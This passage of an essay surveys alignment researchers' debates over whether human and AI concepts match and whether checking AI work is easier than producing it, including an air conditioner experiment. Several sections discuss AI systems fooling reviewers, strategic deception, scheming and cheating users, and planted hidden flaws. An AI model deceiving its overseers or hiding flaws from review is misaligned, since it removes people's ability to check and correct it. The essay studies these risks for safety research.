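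The first author on OpenAI's paper replied that many people were heavily overrating how well humans could explain such features. For example, a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop" didn't activate on most instances of the word, and turned out to respond to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Features also tend to look tidy if you examine only the examples that activate them most strongly. And the 16 million features extracted from GPT-4 preserved only the performance you would get with about 10% of its training compute. A separate reply in the thread called the results weak evidence in either direction, partly because it wasn't clear that the features combined the way human concepts do.

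The first commenter accepted that the evidence was preliminary but wouldn't have expected to find such familiar concepts in anything that fit item 33's description.

Another reader pointed to Yudkowsky's later reply, which allowed for some overlap between human and AI concepts. The reader thought that finding some overlap fell far short of showing that the concepts needed to control or align an AI would match. Language models also learn from human writing, so they might share our concepts even if most other powerful AIs wouldn't.

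Wentworth and David Lorell approached the question mathematically in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, and ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's. Take 2,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, divided into two halves. The bias has two useful properties:

- Mediation: once you know the bias, the first half of the flips tells you nothing more about the second.
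- Redundancy: you can work out the bias, very nearly, from either half alone.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. Suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation. Given the value of Bob's latent, the two halves are independent, yet each half still reveals the value of Alice's. Two independent halves can be certain to give the same value only if that value is already fixed, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

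This gives conditions under which a translation must exist, but leaves open whether "human" or "correction" meets them. The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also strong. One reader of the Yudkowsky post rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis on the grounds that powerful AIs will want to predict the world much better than we do, and may need different concepts to do so. The reader compared us to a four-year-old who thinks governments do bad things because they contain Evil people, a theory that an adult can understand but has no use for.

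### Evidence about aiming

Language models trained to follow instructions usually do what their users mean. One writer argued that this should count against people who had expected it to be hard to build an AI that follows human values. The writer had often heard the reply that an AI would easily understand our values, and that the hard part was always getting it to care about them. The writer answered that these models both understand our intentions and carry them out.

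A reader of the Yudkowsky post thought that training on human feedback was already generalising badly, and cited ChatGPT's answers to moral dilemmas. Someone replied that OpenAI might want ChatGPT to stick to moral principles instead of weighing consequences, because this looks better to the public and the model wasn't making high-stakes decisions. The first reader thought the answers looked even worse than Kant's refusal to let you lie to a murderer about where someone is hiding. The example can't show whether training failed to produce the behaviour OpenAI wanted as long as people disagree about what that behaviour was.

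The behaviour of these models also doesn't show whether training would still work in an AI much more capable than its overseers, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Wentworth. It also has little bearing on Wentworth's *s*, because *s* depends on methods other than ordinary training.

Poor generalisation doesn't show which belief is at fault either. A model trained to be honest might behave badly in a new situation because its concept of honesty differs from ours there, or because it has our concept but training failed to make it act accordingly. To find out, researchers could locate the model's internal representation of honesty and check whether it still matches human judgements in the new situation. If it does and the model still lies, the concept was translated correctly but training failed to aim the model at it.

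## The delta with Christiano: is good work easy to check?

Christiano has sometimes summed up his view as "verification is easier than generation", meaning that checking a piece of work takes less effort than producing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano's underlying intuition is the stronger claim that checking is generally easy. Wentworth gives Christiano approximately zero chance of being basically right about this, compared with the 10–20% he gives Yudkowsky.

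### What follows if checking is easy

Wentworth expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the sink, and researched it in depth, he would find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. One of his examples is a desk and screen that hold your neck at an awkward angle. You adjust without thinking, your neck hurts later, and it takes some investigation to connect the two. If checking were easy, such products would be rare. One commenter had the opposite experience, mostly discovering good ideas they hadn't appreciated when they learned more about popular products.

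Wentworth also thinks large organisations are deeply dysfunctional, and guesses that Christiano considers most of them reasonably efficient. Wentworth attributes most market inefficiency to how hard it is to check work, so if checking were easy, he would expect few low-effort improvements to remain.

This affects how fast Wentworth expects AI to progress. He thinks that soon after AIs become better than humans at developing numerical algorithms on their own, they will make AI algorithms at least a hundred times more efficient, causing a fairly sudden jump in capability. Christiano expects smoother progress, and Wentworth thinks that makes sense if users would already have noticed that their software was bad. A commenter didn't see why AIs passing humans would lead to such a jump, since its size seemed to depend more on how much better than humans they would be.

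This disagreement matters most for delegating alignment research to AI systems, which Wentworth says is the main reason Christiano expects AI to go well. Wentworth thinks that people who don't know what they want, or what to pay attention to, will get research with hidden flaws, much like those in the goods in his house. If checking the research were easy, he would agree that delegating it makes sense.

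Christiano took delegation further in a thought experiment called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question by doing a little work and passing smaller questions to assistants, who do the same, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. If each question splits into three, and this happens five times, there are 363 delegated questions. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake, and any mistake ruins the result. The result is then right only 2.6% of the time. If the people asking the questions catch nine mistakes out of ten, this rises to about 70%. So HCH looks much better to someone who thinks checking is easy. Wentworth's response is to "run away screaming". One commenter objected that HCH is an abstract ideal, like a circle, and that developers could train a single AI to imitate it without building the hierarchy.

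### The air conditioner dispute

Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (April 2022) describes a portable air conditioner rated 4.7 stars on Amazon. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window, so warm air from outside leaked into the house to replace it. A second hose, drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away, would have prevented this. Wentworth thought buyers gave the machine five stars because they felt the cool air in front of it and didn't connect the machine with the heat elsewhere. He argued that slow AI progress wouldn't help people fix problems they didn't notice, just as years of sales hadn't fixed the air conditioner.

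Christiano replied that a single hose was only about 25–30% less efficient, which many buyers might accept for convenience. He found it jarring that Wentworth had trusted a clever argument over so many people's reported experience without exploring the conflict. He estimated the loss by comparing the heat that leaves in the exhaust with the heat that leaks back in:

fraction of cooling lost = (outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside)

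For example, if it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the machine loses 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling.

Christiano also cited the US government's efficiency ratings and tests by the review site Wirecutter. Wentworth found that the government gave about 80% of the weight to a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so leakage hardly mattered. Wirecutter measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine.

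Wentworth decided to test his own single-hose air conditioner with and without a second hose made of cardboard. In *Preregistration*, he committed to measuring the difference between the outdoor temperature and the average of nine readings around a bedroom. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was 100%. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%, since a machine that loses 25% of its cooling would cool 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as well without the loss.

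Wentworth published *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* in June. The outdoor temperature was 85–88°F for most of the testing, and the room was cooler by these amounts:

| | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Machine off | 13.1°F | 13.1°F | – |

Both men had predicted too large an increase. But the room was much cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool or because the room warmed up slowly. Wentworth therefore concluded that his measure mostly hadn't captured the machine's performance. He compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off instead. On high fan, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, which matched his original guess that a second hose would double the effect.

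Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the data. The result does depend on the baseline, because it was cooler outside when he tested the room with the machine off. Correcting for the cool room by subtracting 13.1°F from each figure in the table instead gives an increase of about 60% on high fan and only 28% on low fan. Christiano's formula also gave a much larger effect once Wentworth put in the measured temperatures. With the one-hose exhaust at only about 100°F, it implied an increase of 75–180%.

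The experiment couldn't settle Wentworth's main claim that buyers would pay for a second hose if they understood the problem. He thought a $20 hose was obviously worth adding to a $300–500 machine. An engineer who had worked on consumer products replied that one hose was all a buyer needed, since it had cooled the room to about 66°F, and that anyone who wanted two hoses could already buy a two-hose model. But the room was only about 69°F with the machine off, so the experiment doesn't show that one hose could cool a hot room.

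Checking a household appliance took this much effort and still left room for argument, which is some evidence for Wentworth's view. But he chose the example because he thought it was a clear one, and he acknowledged beforehand that winning the argument would be weak evidence about products in general.

### "Easier" and "easy"

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that neither he nor Christiano thought the air conditioner example had much bearing on alignment. His main objection was that Wentworth had argued against "verification is easy" instead of "verification is easier than generation." Verification can take less effort than generation and still be too hard for people to do.

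Suppose a product takes 100 hours to make and 10 hours to check, and the buyer has one hour. Verification is easier than generation because it takes a tenth of the time, but it still isn't easy for this buyer, who has to guess whether the product is any good. Christiano's claim could therefore be true even if Wentworth's house were full of such products. Shah said he didn't care about hidden flaws in a refrigerator unless noticing them would be harder than making a better one from scratch.

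Delegating saves the buyer 90 hours of work, but only if the buyer can find nine more hours for checking. Otherwise, the buyer gains nothing from checking being easier than making. Christiano hopes that AI can help with the checking the buyer has no time to do. He has pointed out that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone has identified it. If confirming a flaw takes ten minutes, the buyer could ask another AI to look for flaws and check six of its reports in the hour. This works only if the other AI finds the flaws that matter.

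Shah's distinction doesn't remove the whole disagreement, because Wentworth has also denied that verification is easier than generation in the case that matters. In the 2022 post *Alignment MVP*, Jan Leike, then a head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI just good enough to speed up alignment research. Wentworth replied that training an AI to produce research that reviewers like would also reward it for fooling them. He argued that only a small fraction of the ten-page proposals that looked good would be good. Another participant gave an example in which 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals looked promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those were correct, so a promising proposal chosen at random would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

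Christiano answered that the same counting argument would apply to proposals by humans. Wentworth thought humans had an advantage because they can examine the thinking that led to their own proposals, while an AI might find it easier to fake a line of reasoning that humans could follow. Christiano expected fooling people to be easier than doing good work if the review was short, but he thought good work would quickly become easier with a long review and well-informed critics. They agreed that one crux was whether evaluation becomes easier than generation only once you are almost perfect at evaluating.

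### Christiano's own position

Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, said Wentworth's post didn't describe Christiano's views well. According to Xu, Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy or that delegation is fundamentally viable. For example, he thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job, and takes this into account when hiring.

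Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano didn't reply to the post about his views, but his comments from 2022 mostly support Xu. He did write that verification is "much, much easier" than generation in virtually every field of research and development. He argued that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and that testing a computer chip is much easier than building one. But he placed alignment somewhere between mathematics, where checking is much easier, and fields that rest on complicated judgements.

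Christiano also saw many ways that delegating alignment work could fail. AI systems might become dangerous before they were good at alignment, or people might not be able to tell what counted as progress. He thought getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as humans doing the research themselves. These views are much more cautious than the position Wentworth describes.

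One commenter on the 2024 post suggested a different delta. Wentworth and Christiano have both watched alignment researchers argue for years without agreeing, so they probably have similar opinions about how hard it is to check alignment arguments now. They may disagree mainly about how much easier checking would become if superhuman AIs did the arguing. In that case, we couldn't learn much about who is right from evidence about refrigerators and monitors.

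### Delegating when checking is hard

Shah also gave an argument for delegation that doesn't depend on work being easy to check. Suppose people can't affect the pace of AI progress, capabilities increase fairly gradually, and new safety problems appear along the way. At some point people will have AIs twice as smart as themselves and need to align AIs four times as smart. If they have failed to align the current AIs, more research by humans alone is unlikely to change much, so they lose little by delegating. If they have succeeded, the aligned AIs will improve their chances of aligning the smarter ones.

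This leaves out the case that worries Wentworth, in which AIs with no intent to harm anyone produce bad research that nobody recognises as bad. Research by humans alone might be better in that case, although humans would have to check that too. Shah also acknowledged that if people can slow AI progress, the difficulty of verification affects whether they should.

By 2026 Shah was comparing AI-driven alignment research to hiring. More capable staff can do more work, but some may be disruptive, and others may produce work that looks good only because their employer is bad at judging it. He thought these risks were more severe with AI. He also disputed that Google DeepMind planned to leave alignment to AI, just as he wouldn't describe hiring researchers as having other people solve the problem.

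Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that this would be like hiring ten thousand copies of a person who thought 50 times faster than anyone else. If some of them worked in recruitment, one bad hire could lead to many more. Kokotajlo also listed ways that current AI systems cheat and mislead their users. Shah answered that human employees do similar things, and that he would be optimistic enough to work on something else if these were the only problems. He didn't find the evidence so far very reassuring about AIs that might scheme against people, because current systems aren't capable enough for us to learn much from them.

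### One property that nobody can check

Xu accused Wentworth of switching between the claim that some properties are hard to verify, which is easy to defend, and the claim that all or most important properties are, which is much harder to show. For example, a chair may affect your posture in subtle ways, but you can see at once whether it has a backrest.

Wentworth replied that he needed only one property that was both hard to verify and necessary for survival. His candidates were whether an AI is strategically deceptive, whether it is building another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" carry over to new situations as ours do. On reflection, he also endorsed a version of the stronger claim, reasoning that people can usually delegate whatever is easy to check, so the properties that are hard to check become the main obstacle.

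Xu answered that "strategic deception" covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. If a training method often produced deceptive AIs, developers could stop using it until they understood the problem better. They could also study simple kinds of deception to learn about more complicated ones.

Suppose reviewers have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt at deception. After ten attempts, there is a 97% chance that they have caught at least one, which would give them something to study. But if the first attempt is fatal, they have a 70% chance of missing it.

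Christiano and Wentworth had disagreed about this before. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching bad work was enough to make delegation useful.

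Xu wasn't especially optimistic about training away deception. He thought current understanding was so poor that people committed to building a powerful AI would have a fairly low chance of finding everything that could kill them. The person he was talking to was similarly pessimistic, but was less confident than Xu that companies would stop when they found deceptive behaviour. This person concluded that the ease of verification explained little of their disagreement with Xu, and took this as evidence that it wasn't the main disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano.

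### NP and the problem of vagueness

Some commenters looked to computer science for an answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Most computer scientists believe that for some of these problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one, which would mean that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is smaller than NP. Wentworth gives a 10–15% chance that P and NP are the same.

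But he argued that NP is a misleading guide, because it contains only problems with solutions that are easy to check. Outside NP, generating a solution can be easier than checking one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. Christiano had replied that a customer who couldn't tell whether a program would stop could just ask for a clearer one. Wentworth worried that someone might deliberately write a program that only looked clear.

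Wentworth's example of an everyday problem outside NP was choosing the refrigerator that best served his long-term values. He couldn't write a test for this, even with unlimited computing power, because he didn't understand his values well enough. A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the computer science sense. If Wentworth could write a quick procedure for scoring refrigerators, a computer could score each one and pick the best, so finding the answer would be easy too. The difficulty is in deciding what to check, which has little to do with NP.

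Several readers wanted Wentworth to state the delta more precisely. The reader who criticized the moderators' decision to curate the post thought he hadn't explained why delegation is hard when verification is hard. They also wanted him to discuss proposals more recent than HCH, including research in which AIs debate each other. The moderator conceded that a clearer list of research or factual disagreements would have made the post more valuable.

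Another commenter noted that almost everyone would agree you could find ways to improve a product given enough time, so the important question was how much time. The 100-hour example suggests that a precise version would also need to specify details such as who is checking, what help they have and which flaws they must not miss.

### Checking alignment research

Formal proofs are a clear case of verification being easier than generation. A proof may be very hard to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a computer can check each step. People then need only confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

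Wentworth and Christiano would both expect this of mathematics, so it doesn't help decide between them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei expects AI to be much stronger at tasks whose answers are easy to verify, because those tasks are easier to solve. AI's success at them therefore doesn't show how well people can check other work.

Alignment researchers could use the same kind of proof, but they would still have to decide what to prove. A computer could confirm that an AI never breaks a certain rule, but people might still not know whether following that rule is enough to keep them safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about delegating research to AIs when people can evaluate it with experiments or formal methods. He hopes this research can then help people delegate the more conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate.

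AI could also get better at tasks that are hard to score, which would make it more plausible that AI can do useful alignment research. But a higher score would show only that the work had improved in ways the graders could recognise, and Wentworth worries about flaws they would miss. More capable AIs might be better at finding such flaws in each other's work, or at hiding them.

A more direct test would be to plant flaws in alignment research and measure how often reviewers find them, with and without AI help. Christiano looked at entries from a contest to write innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that the tricks were fairly easy to recognise once pointed out. He asked for examples that were hard to recognise even then. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common.
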